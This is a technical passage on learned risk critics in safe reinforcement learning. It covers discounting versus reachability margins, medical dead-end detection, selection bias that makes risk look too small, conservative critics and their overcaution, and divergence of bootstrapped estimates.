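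No single correction factor can turn discounted scores back into probabilities, because the distortion depends on how long the failure takes to happen. In the four-barrier plant, a discount factor of 0.7 lowers the score of state 1 from 0.00122 to 0.00038, less than a third of the true value. In state 3, which is closer to the catastrophe, it lowers the score from 0.111 to 0.073, about two thirds of the true value.

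Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two options. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10% chance of failing on the next step scores 0.099, while certain failure in 300 steps scores 0.049, so an agent that always chose the lower score would choose the certain failure.

### Margins from reachability analysis

Control engineers ask a different question, which is whether the system can still avoid failure if it does its best from now on. This is the subject of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. The engineer defines a margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. The safety value is the best achievable worst-case margin:

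$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The method finds how close the system ever gets to failure under each policy $\pi$, then picks the policy for which this minimum distance is largest. If $V(s)$ is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

The value obeys its own consistency equation for steps without randomness, $V(s) = \min\{\ell(s), \max_a V(s')\}$. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made it learnable by adding a discount factor. In this notation, the time-discounted safety Bellman equation is

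$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

They used it to learn safe regions and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Classical numerical methods, which divide the state space into a grid, can handle only about five.

The output is a distance, and it describes the best available policy instead of the current one. It can therefore disagree completely with a failure probability about the same car:

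| Situation | Failure probability under the current driver | Discounted probability, factor 0.99 | Best worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| This driver will hit an obstacle in 200 steps, but a careful driver would clear it by 3 metres | 1 | 0.13 | +3 metres |
| The brakes have failed and a collision in 3 steps is unavoidable | 1 | 0.97 | negative |
| This driver hits the obstacle on the next step one time in 100 and otherwise stays safe, and a careful driver would clear it by 3 metres | 0.01 | 0.0099 | +3 metres |

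Measuring the margin in feet would change every value but not the set of safe states, so it makes no sense to compare a margin with a 5% risk limit.

Randomness also makes the sign of the value harder to interpret. Some equations for random systems, such as the one in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average the value over possible next states. If the next state has a value of +10 metres nine times out of ten and −5 metres otherwise, the average is positive, at +8.5 metres, even though failure is unavoidable one time in ten.

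Recent papers still use the discounted equation. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) starts from it to train safety values for humanoid robots, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents.

### Why designers discount anyway

The main reason is that discounting makes repeated updates converge. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $d$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one round of updates, because $\gamma$ multiplies the only part of the target that depends on the estimates. Such an update is called a contraction. Repeating it shrinks any initial error towards zero, and it can have only one fixed point. With a factor of 0.99, the largest error at least halves every 69 rounds.

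The discount also rules out wrong solutions in settings where, unlike in the plant, episodes can go on forever. Suppose a patrol robot circles endlessly between two safe rooms. Without a discount, a failure probability of 1 in both rooms satisfies the equation just as the correct value of 0 does. With a discount, the risk in each room must equal $\gamma^2$ times itself, so it can only be 0. The undiscounted margin equation also has wrong solutions. For example, if every true margin is above −100 metres, a value of −100 metres in every state satisfies it.

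There is also a practical reason to discount. When Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount factor in their navigation tasks, high scores spread outwards from the obstacles. This gave earlier warning, but when the factor was too high, the critic no longer clearly separated safe states from unsafe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise describe the discount as a way to limit how far back a failure affects earlier scores.

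One remedy is to start with a low discount factor, which makes learning fast, and raise it towards 1 during training. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* for problems in which a vehicle must reach a target without hitting anything. They proved that an exact solution at any stage may miss some workable starting states but never marks an unworkable one as workable, and that under mild conditions the marked set grows to include all the workable states as the factor approaches 1.

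The safety-only equation of Fisac and colleagues has no such guarantee. Suppose a vehicle will keep 10 metres from every obstacle for 199 steps and then, whatever it does, crash with a margin of −1 metre. Its true value is −1, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted value is about +8.5, so the critic classifies the vehicle as safe. The discounted value is still +1.0 with a factor of 0.999, and it falls to −0.8 with 0.9999. The higher factor slows training, because the error is guaranteed to halve only about every 6,900 rounds, instead of every 69 with a factor of 0.99.

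Even the cautious version loses its guarantee when a neural network replaces the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success where its own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. For the simple cars, they eliminated these errors by running the policy in a simulator before trusting the prediction. This check is only as reliable as the simulator is accurate.

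In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) try to do without the discount. They argue that discounting makes critics so inaccurate that designers must add cautious thresholds, which restrict the agent further. Their critic has only two outputs, safe or doomed, and is designed for systems in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. They proved that every solution of the undiscounted equation identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever, except one useless solution that labels every state doomed. To avoid that solution, they train with examples of states known to be safe. In a preliminary pendulum test, their method did better than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues.

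*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the problem by working backwards over a limited number of steps, so the values can't diverge even with a discount factor of 1. The paper still includes discounting as an option because discounting rewards reaching a goal sooner, which gives the network more to learn from.

Theorists also disagree about what a discounted safety value should mean. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 equation for adding the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives an update whose fixed point exactly matches a discounted value from control theory. This defines the number precisely but does not remove the discount.

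### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) set the factor to 1 from the start in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and defined a dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They wanted to find treatments that lead to dead ends without having to work out the best treatment, so that doctors could avoid the dangerous ones.

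Their critic uses a reward of −1 for a transition into death and 0 otherwise, and it assumes the best possible treatment afterwards. They prove that the negative of its exact value, $-Q_D(s,a)$, is the minimum probability of death after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$. This differs from all three quantities in the table because it is an undiscounted probability, like the first, but describes the best policy, like the margin. This minimum equals 1 for every treatment exactly when the patient is in a dead end. Below 1, it combines the chances of entering a dead end, dying at once and dying later by bad luck despite the best care.

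Given this value, a policy should choose a treatment with a probability of at most $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. If a treatment carries at least an 80% chance of death even with ideal care afterwards, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps and treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. A single set of readings doesn't satisfy the Markov property, so a separate network first condensed each patient's history into a state. Each record covers at most 72 hours, or 18 steps, and ends in discharge or death, so a discount isn't needed to remove endless loops.

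A second network estimated the best achievable chance of recovery, as a check on the first. The system raised a red flag when the typical treatment for a patient had an estimated minimum risk of death above about 25% and a chance of recovery below 75%. A dead end is defined by a minimum risk of death of 100%, far above the red-flag threshold. Fatemi and colleagues chose these thresholds because they gave the fewest errors, and they warn against treating a red flag as a proven dead end.

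The scores are not reliable as probabilities. Deaths are rare in the records, so Fatemi and colleagues added two final transitions from patients who died to every training batch of 64. Deaths therefore appear several times as often in training as in the records, which raises the estimated risk. They also expect their learning algorithm to underestimate risk, which would have the opposite effect.

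On patients held out of training, the flags rose well before death:

| Finding | Patients who died | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged as harmful 24 hours before death | more than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients already on an apparently unavoidable path to death up to 48 hours before | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Even small false-positive rates matter here because the held-out group contained 2,660 patients who survived and only 282 who died. If the 48-hour rates apply to all of them, the system flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. Each of those five is a counterexample to the claim that death was unavoidable for flagged patients. Persistent flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died stayed on red for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

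Fatemi and colleagues also looked at 151 patients around the time of their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and until then survivors and non-survivors had looked very similar. By the critic's estimates, safer treatments than the ones doctors gave were available when the values began to fall. If correct, this would be the most useful finding, but old records can't confirm it because they don't show what would have happened under the other treatments. The critic may also be extrapolating to treatments that doctors rarely gave to such patients. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the system on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice.

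## Why choosing the lowest-risk action makes risk look too small

When an agent chooses the action with the lowest risk score, that score on average understates the action's risk, even if the risk critic's errors average out to zero before the choice is made. An action can have the lowest score because it is safe, or because its score came out too low by chance.

The bias is older than risk critics. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, named it as a prime cause of failure when researchers combined Q-learning with neural networks. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward following each action. Its target adds the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

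$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The maximum favours actions whose values are too high by mistake, so in reward learning the bias is known as overestimation. A critic that assumes the agent will act as safely as possible replaces the maximum with a minimum, and the sign flips. If every score is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big] \le \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

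because the lowest score can't be higher than the score of the truly safest action, which is right on average. The intensive-care critic is exposed to this bias because it takes such a minimum over 25 treatments. In reachability analysis, the critic takes the largest margin over the available actions, so noise makes the margin look too wide.

### Ten actions with the same risk

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true failure probability of 0.05. The critic's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the expected lowest score is $0.05 - 1.54 \times 0.02 \approx 0.019$, less than 40% of the true risk. The bias grows with the number of actions:

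| Number of actions | Expected lowest score | Chance that some action scores below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.039 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.027 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.019 | 82% |
| 25 | 0.011 | 99% |
| 100 | about 0 | over 99.9% |

The result does not depend much on the shape of the noise. Thrun and Schwartz showed that when errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the best score among $m$ equally good actions is off by $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, before discounting. With the same standard deviation of 0.02, the expected lowest score is 0.022.

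The assumption of independence matters more, because a network tends to make similar errors on similar actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a bound that doesn't require independence. Applied to risk, if the errors on $m$ equally risky actions sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the lowest score is below the true risk by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. In the example, the lowest score is therefore 0.043 or less for any pattern of errors that meets those conditions.

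All ten actions here are equally risky, so the agent's choice doesn't increase its actual risk. Choosing the lowest score can increase that risk when some actions are less familiar than others. Suppose the critic correctly scores one familiar action at 0.05, while ten unfamiliar actions each have a true risk of 0.10 and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. In 82% of cases, at least one unfamiliar action scores below 0.05, and the agent takes an action twice as risky as the familiar one.

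### How the error reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping uses the lowest score in a state as the training target for the action that led there. Suppose every action in an earlier state B leads to one of many states like the one with ten actions. The correct score for each action in B is still 0.05, but its targets average 0.019. Suppose B also has ten actions, with errors of the same size around 0.019, and the critic can't output negative numbers. An action that leads to B then gets a target that averages less than 0.001, although its true risk is 0.05.

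In practice, the errors may shrink along with the scores. If their standard deviation stays at 40% of the average score, each round of selection multiplies the target by about 0.38, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.019 and then to 0.007. More records of moves out of B would not correct this, because the targets are too low. The scores in the later states have to become more accurate first.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the errors also differ from state to state, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. This is separate from divergence, in which the updates themselves amplify errors without limit.

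### When the bias is absent and when it returns

A critic that evaluates a fixed policy has no selection bias. Its target uses an action sampled from the policy regardless of that action's estimated risk, so if the errors in the later state's estimates average zero, the resulting errors in the target do too. The four-barrier plant is an example, because the crew follows the same repair routine whatever the estimates are.

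Many risk critics sample the next action from the policy but still underestimate risk, because developers train the policy to lower the critic's scores. Each policy update makes low-scoring actions more likely, including those that score low by mistake. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument from reward learning to show that, under certain conditions, even a small policy update that follows the critic's errors leaves the new policy's cost underestimated, without any explicit minimum over actions. Recovery RL's recovery policy is exposed to this bias because it is trained only to lower the risk score.

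Selection can also happen after training. If an agent proposes several actions and executes the one with the lowest score, that score is biased low even if the critic's scores for the proposals are right on average. Blocking actions that score above a limit and sampling again has a similar effect. With a limit of 0.03, the critic from the example has a 16% chance of passing an action whose true risk is 0.05. If the agent can try ten different actions with that risk, the chance that at least one passes rises to 82%.

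Developers face the same problem when they compare ten policies by estimated risk and report the lowest estimate. They can avoid it by estimating the risk of the policy they chose again, from data they didn't use to choose it.

### Measured underestimation

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for the reward version of the bias in DQN, a Q-learning system that plays Atari games, by comparing its value estimates with the rewards its final policies earned. The estimates were consistently too high, in some games vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. This happened even though the games were deterministic and the network was flexible, which should have made accurate estimates easier.

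Studies of the risk version mostly measure cost instead of failure probability. The environment assigns a cost to unsafe events, such as touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, and the critic estimates the expected discounted total. A discounted failure probability is a special case of this total. The agent has to maximize reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested SAC-Lag, which learns from stored off-policy data. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks shown, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often exceeded the cost limit.

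Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per comparison and found consistent, significant underestimation in two other methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO restricts how far each update can change the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts a penalty on cost the way an engineering controller would. Both learn from fresh data collected by the current policy, so the problem isn't confined to off-policy learning.

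These comparisons show that the estimates were too low, but they don't isolate selection as the cause, because a critic that has seen few accidents can also score everything near zero. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives evidence of this second problem from five navigation tasks where costs were rare. Critics underestimated the cost early in training, and agents exceeded the cost limit both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues consider this underestimation the major bottleneck for such tasks, more than how the agent explores.

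Their own method, COX-Q, explores actions that might bring high rewards. Where the estimated cost is above the limit, it looks for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost, and it shortens any step that would push the estimated cost over the limit. They acknowledge that this controls the real cost only if the cost estimates are accurate. COX-Q's estimates became accurate as training went on, while those of the competing off-policy methods stayed too high or fluctuated.

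The costs in all three studies were common enough to measure by running the policy. If failures were rare, 100 episodes would usually contain none, and a critic that always output zero would look perfectly accurate.

### Why limits need accurate levels

An agent that only has to pick the safest action needs its risk scores to be in the right order. If every score is 0.03 too low, or half of what it should be, the agent still picks the same action. Van Hasselt and colleagues make this point about rewards, where raising all the values equally leaves the policy no worse.

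A limit compares the score with a fixed number, so the score's level matters too. Wu and colleagues describe how estimation errors affect training methods that put a penalty weight on cost. The program raises the weight when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimate is below. Suppose the limit is 0.03, the true risk is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.019. The program then lowers the weight when it should raise it, and the next policy takes more risks. In the basic form of the problem, the ideal weight is infinite just above the limit and zero just below it, so a small error near the limit can reverse the training signal.

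Ranking actions by estimated risk is safe only if errors in the estimates don't change the order, but choosing the lowest estimate favours actions that errors have placed ahead of safer ones. In the example with unfamiliar actions, each action's score was correct on average, yet the agent usually chose an action that was worse than the familiar one.

### Scoring the chosen action with a second critic

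*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to score it. If the two sets' errors are independent, the second set's error is unrelated to the choice, so its score for the chosen action is right on average.

The following table applies this and other corrections to the ten actions of true risk 0.05, assuming that different critics make independent errors:

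| Method | Expected score of the chosen action |
|---|---|
| One critic chooses and scores | 0.019 |
| Average of four critics | 0.035 |
| Larger of two critics' scores for each action | 0.037 |
| Average of four critics plus half their standard deviation | 0.042 |
| Average of four critics plus twice their standard deviation | 0.057 |
| One critic chooses and another scores | 0.050 |

When actions differ in risk, the second critic's average score is higher than the lowest risk available, because the first critic sometimes picks the wrong action. Van Hasselt found the equivalent effect for rewards, where the method sometimes underestimates the maximum. This is not a drawback for a monitor, which should report the risk of the action the agent is about to take.

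In the original version of the method, each recorded step trains only one of the two critics, so both are noisier than a single critic trained on all the data would be. It is also hard to make the critics' errors independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the bias remains, and the expected score in the example is 0.035. Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built for Atari, uses an older copy of the same network as the second critic. Its estimates were much closer to the true values than DQN's, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) finds that, with approximation errors, more than one set of estimates can nearly satisfy the update, so training may settle on the wrong one.

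Averaging estimates reduces the noise, but *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) notes that the average of a finite number of biased estimates is still biased. That paper instead uses the least optimistic of several estimates, which for risk is the highest. Gao and colleagues tested using the larger of two cost critics' estimates on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to remaining correlation between the networks.

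### Raising the estimate where it is uncertain

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use

$$\hat Q_{\text{upper}}(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the critics' scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The idea is that the critics disagree most where data are scarce, so the correction is largest for unfamiliar actions. They used four or six critics and set $k$ to 0.5 on all but one task. They also changed the training objective to keep the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit.

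A larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value reduced the reward. With $k = 0$, the agent exceeded the limit much more often, and on two tasks it never learned to stay within it. In the last two weeks of a four-week test on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, the method missed the advertisers' return-on-investment targets 17–18% of the time, compared with 20–23% for its competitors. It also brought in far more payments, so caution doesn't always reduce performance.

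No single value of $k$ is right everywhere. If $\sigma$ equals the true size of the errors, $k$ must be 1.54 to cancel the selection bias for ten equally risky actions and about 2.5 for a hundred. The standard deviation also misses errors that all the critics share. If none of them was trained on data from a dangerous region, they may all give it a score near zero. In a button-pressing task with rare costs, Wu and colleagues' supposed upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

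### Training the critic to overestimate

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the caution into a single critic. To the usual squared error they add a term that the training program also minimises:

$$\alpha\big(\text{average score of recorded actions} - \text{average score of the policy's actions}\big)$$

This raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the records, which counteracts selection bias where the policy creates it. The weight $\alpha$ controls the amount of overestimation.

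The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the threshold. This brings back the selection effect, because the lowest score tends to belong to an action whose risk was underestimated. With 100 independent errors, the lowest would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, and the deliberate overestimate has to offset that. The real effect is probably smaller, because similar actions tend to have similar errors.

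Across five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, agents failed quite a few times early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the failure rate stays within the limit after every policy update. But the proof requires an overestimate larger than

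$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ limits how far one update can change the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the values Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, this comes to 28. A critic whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't overestimate by that much, so at such settings the evidence for the method is its experimental results.

### Remembering unsafe states

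Gao and colleagues call their method MICE. It stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost $c^I$ that it adds to the critic's target:

$$y = c + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')$$

The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic underestimates cost and falls when it overestimates cost. In tests, the gap between estimated and true cost shrank towards zero, and agents exceeded the limit less often than with the original methods while earning similar rewards.

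The extra cost depends on where the agent is, and this seems to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, performance dropped, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant adds the same amount everywhere, so the agent can't use it to tell which places to avoid.

MICE stores unsafe states, so some agent must already have entered them, although Gao and colleagues suggest taking them from existing records when new accidents would be too expensive. Setting $\beta$ is harder when failures are rare, because it requires the true cost, which they approximate by adding up the costs along recent runs of the current policy. They set the limit at 25 units of cost per episode, so recent runs contained plenty of information. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, this step would again require counting failures, which recent runs would rarely contain.

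### When overestimated risk stops useful work

A cautious critic can block actions that are well within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05, an action's true risk is 0.02 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. If designers add two standard deviations to each score, the critic blocks the action about 69% of the time. Resampling can help if there are many acceptable actions, but in a difficult situation there may be only one.

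Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, normally updates its networks 20 times for each step of experience. Li and colleagues found that at this rate, on tasks where the cost was either 0 or 1, CAL's policy quickly became too cautious to earn much reward, so they reduced the rate to one update per step.

They also tested several methods in simulated traffic, where a car that failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds timed out. These are the results from 2,000 test drives per scenario:

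| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Timeouts, overtaking | Collisions, T-junction | Timeouts, T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 36 | 17 |
| ORAC | 97 | 887 | 28 | 86 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 21 | 5 |

In an overtaking test, ORAC had half as many collisions as CAL but failed to finish 44% of its drives. COX-Q had about as few collisions as ORAC and no timeouts. Li and colleagues gave ORAC and COX-Q the same kind of critic and changed only how they explored, so an agent can become too cautious because of where it collects data, not only how its critic computes scores. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

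Overestimates and underestimates also get corrected differently. An agent that avoids an action because its score is too high collects no new data on it, so the score can stay too high indefinitely. Gao and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the overestimate for an avoided action doesn't spread far to earlier states. When the score is too low, the agent tends to choose the action and collect new data, but if failures are rare, it may take the action many times before a failure raises the score.

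## When the estimates diverge

A risk critic can go wrong even without selection bias, which requires a choice between actions. When the critic evaluates a single fixed policy, its updates can still enlarge its own errors. The estimates then move further from the truth with every round of training, even if every recorded transition is correct and the model could represent the right answer. This divergence requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, and any two of them are manageable. Sutton and Barto named the combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

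Most risk critics have all three ingredients: they are neural networks, they take their targets from a copy of themselves, and they learn from stored transitions that an older or different policy produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN, the Atari system, has the same ingredients.

### Two states that never fail

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a two-state example in 1997. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to itself. Neither state is a failure, so the true risk is zero in both. The model has a single weight $w$ and estimates the risk as $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2. Setting $w = 0$ makes both estimates exactly right.

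With function approximation, a TD update changes the weight, not the estimate itself. It moves $w$ in proportion to the TD error times the amount by which the estimate changes with $w$, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. Both states have $2\gamma w$ as their target, so the two updates are proportional to

$$\text{state 1: } (2\gamma w - w) \times 1 = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$
$$\text{state 2: } (2\gamma w - 2w) \times 2 = 4(\gamma - 1)\,w$$

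If the data contain both states equally often, the average update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6\gamma - 5)\,w$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 5/6, the combined change from updating both states has the same sign as $w$, so any error in $w$ grows. An update in state 1 raises $w$ towards its target, but the target also depends on $w$ and rises twice as fast. An update in state 2 lowers $w$, but only slightly when $\gamma$ is near 1, because the target is almost equal to the current estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step size of 0.1 and $w$ starting at 0.01, the estimated risk in state 2 passes 100% in fewer than 90 updates and keeps rising.

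Removing any one ingredient cures this:

- With a table, state 2 has its own estimate, which shrinks to zero, and the estimate for state 1 follows it.
- With counting, the targets are the actual outcomes, which are all zero, so every update shrinks $w$.
- With on-policy data, state 2 appears often enough for its small corrections to win.

To see how often is enough, let $p$ be the share of updates that come from state 1. The weight grows when

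$$p > \frac{4(1-\gamma)}{3-2\gamma}$$

Suppose each run starts in state 1 and continues after every step with probability $\gamma$. State 1 then makes up a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the on-policy data, and the average update is $-(1-\gamma)(1+2\gamma)\,w$. This update shrinks $w$ for every discount factor below 1.

| Discount factor | Share of state 1 in on-policy data | Share above which $w$ grows |
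|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Risk estimation calls for a discount factor near 1, but at 0.99 the estimates diverge once the data contain state 1 about four times too often. This conflicts with the advice on coverage. Cheng and Weare made bootstrapping efficient by spreading starting points evenly over rarely visited states, but they used a table. With a model that shares weights between states, the same sampling can make training unstable.

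### Why on-policy data help

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains the general result for linear models, which compute each estimate as a weighted sum of features. Each round of learning has two steps. The first computes new targets, which multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$, provided the distance weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The second replaces the targets with the closest estimates that the model can represent. If the data come from the policy itself, "closest" uses the same weights, and this step can't increase the distance. With other data it can, and an increase by a factor of more than $1/\gamma$ (just over 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$) may undo the reduction from the first step.

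The guarantee assumes a linear model and a fixed policy. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that on-policy training can also diverge. When the agent acts on its own estimates, those estimates also determine which data it collects next.

The best-known counterexample comes from Baird (1995). Rawat describes it as a star of six states in which states 1 to 5 all lead to state 6, and state 6 leads to itself. All rewards are zero. Each state's estimate combines its own weight with one that all six states share. If training samples every transition equally often and state 6 starts with a high enough estimate, the shared weight goes up five times for each time it goes down, and it grows without limit. Sharing one weight is enough to cause this, even though the model has seven weights for six states and so isn't short of parameters.

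### Impossible values in deep networks

These examples are contrived, and DQN learned to play many Atari games despite having all three ingredients. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, investigated why. They trained variants of DQN on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They varied how the program computes its targets, how many steps it looks ahead before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly training favours transitions with large TD errors. Favouring such transitions makes the data more off-policy.

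Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues counted the runs whose estimates went beyond that. Basic Q-learning did so in 61% of runs, with large differences between settings:

| Setting | Q-learning runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Looking 1 step ahead | 94% |
| Looking 10 steps ahead | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
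| Larger network | 67% |
| All transitions equally likely | 52% |
| Strong preference for large TD errors | 77% |

With Q-learning, larger networks diverged more often. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a flexible network should behave more like a table. Correcting selection bias without a separate network for the targets reduced the overall share of runs that produced impossible values from 61% to 33%. The most stable versions computed their targets with an older copy of the network. One of these, double Q-learning, produced impossible values in about 10% of runs overall, but strong prioritisation raised its rate from 2% to 23%.

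The estimates did not become infinite in any run, but they often climbed past a million and then came back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this in the two-state example by adding a second learnable weight $u$, so that the estimates became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The estimates first seemed to diverge and then settled at zero.

This is only partly reassuring for a risk critic. If a system already blocks actions while its critic is training, a temporary explosion in the estimates affects real decisions. The count also misses many errors. Realistic values in these games were usually far below 100, so an estimate of 90 could be badly wrong without counting as impossible. Agents with impossible values generally played worse, but some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.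 A monitor that compares a score with a fixed limit would fail in such a case.

### How one update changes other estimates

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote one training step as a change in the estimates themselves. For a small step size $\alpha$,

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha\, K D\,(TQ - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the list of all current estimates and $TQ$ lists their bootstrapped targets. $D$ contains the share of each state and action in the data, and $K$ contains the amount by which an update to one estimate changes each of the others. In the two-state example, an update that raises the estimate for state 1 by 0.01 raises the estimate for state 2 by 0.02. The equation multiplies the three ingredients of the triad together.

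Achiam and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with a small enough step size, training converges if

$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} d_j\,|K_{ij}|}{d_i\,K_{ii}} \le \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

for every state–action pair $i$, where $d_i$ is its share of the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the combined influence of all other pairs on an estimate must be at most 0.5% of the influence of its own updates. At 0.7 the limit is about 18%. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and it isn't necessary: the two-state example violates it even with on-policy data, where it converges.

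They also describe how missing data can start a feedback loop. If an action never appears in the records, its estimate changes only when updates to other actions also shift it. If they shift it slightly upward, bootstrapping passes the increase to earlier states, and updates to those states raise the missing action's estimate again.

One remedy, PreQN, adjusts each batch of updates to cancel the effect that learning from one example has on the estimates for the others in the batch. It trained stably on standard simulated-robot tasks without a target network and performed near or above the level of the best methods of the time, but it requires a lot of computation.

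### Critics built on pretrained features

A developer who wants a risk critic for a language-model agent might freeze the language model and train only a small linear layer on its internal features. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, studied the nearest equivalent in six control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. After training an agent in the usual way, they froze its value network, used the last hidden layer as features, and fitted a new linear critic to estimate the final policy's total discounted reward.

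They trained the critic mainly by fitted Q-iteration, which computes all targets with the current critic, fits a new critic to them completely, and repeats. The data always included a million samples from the policy under evaluation. They then added samples from random behaviour or from a worse policy. The added samples generally made the estimates worse, although extra correct data rarely does much harm in ordinary supervised learning.

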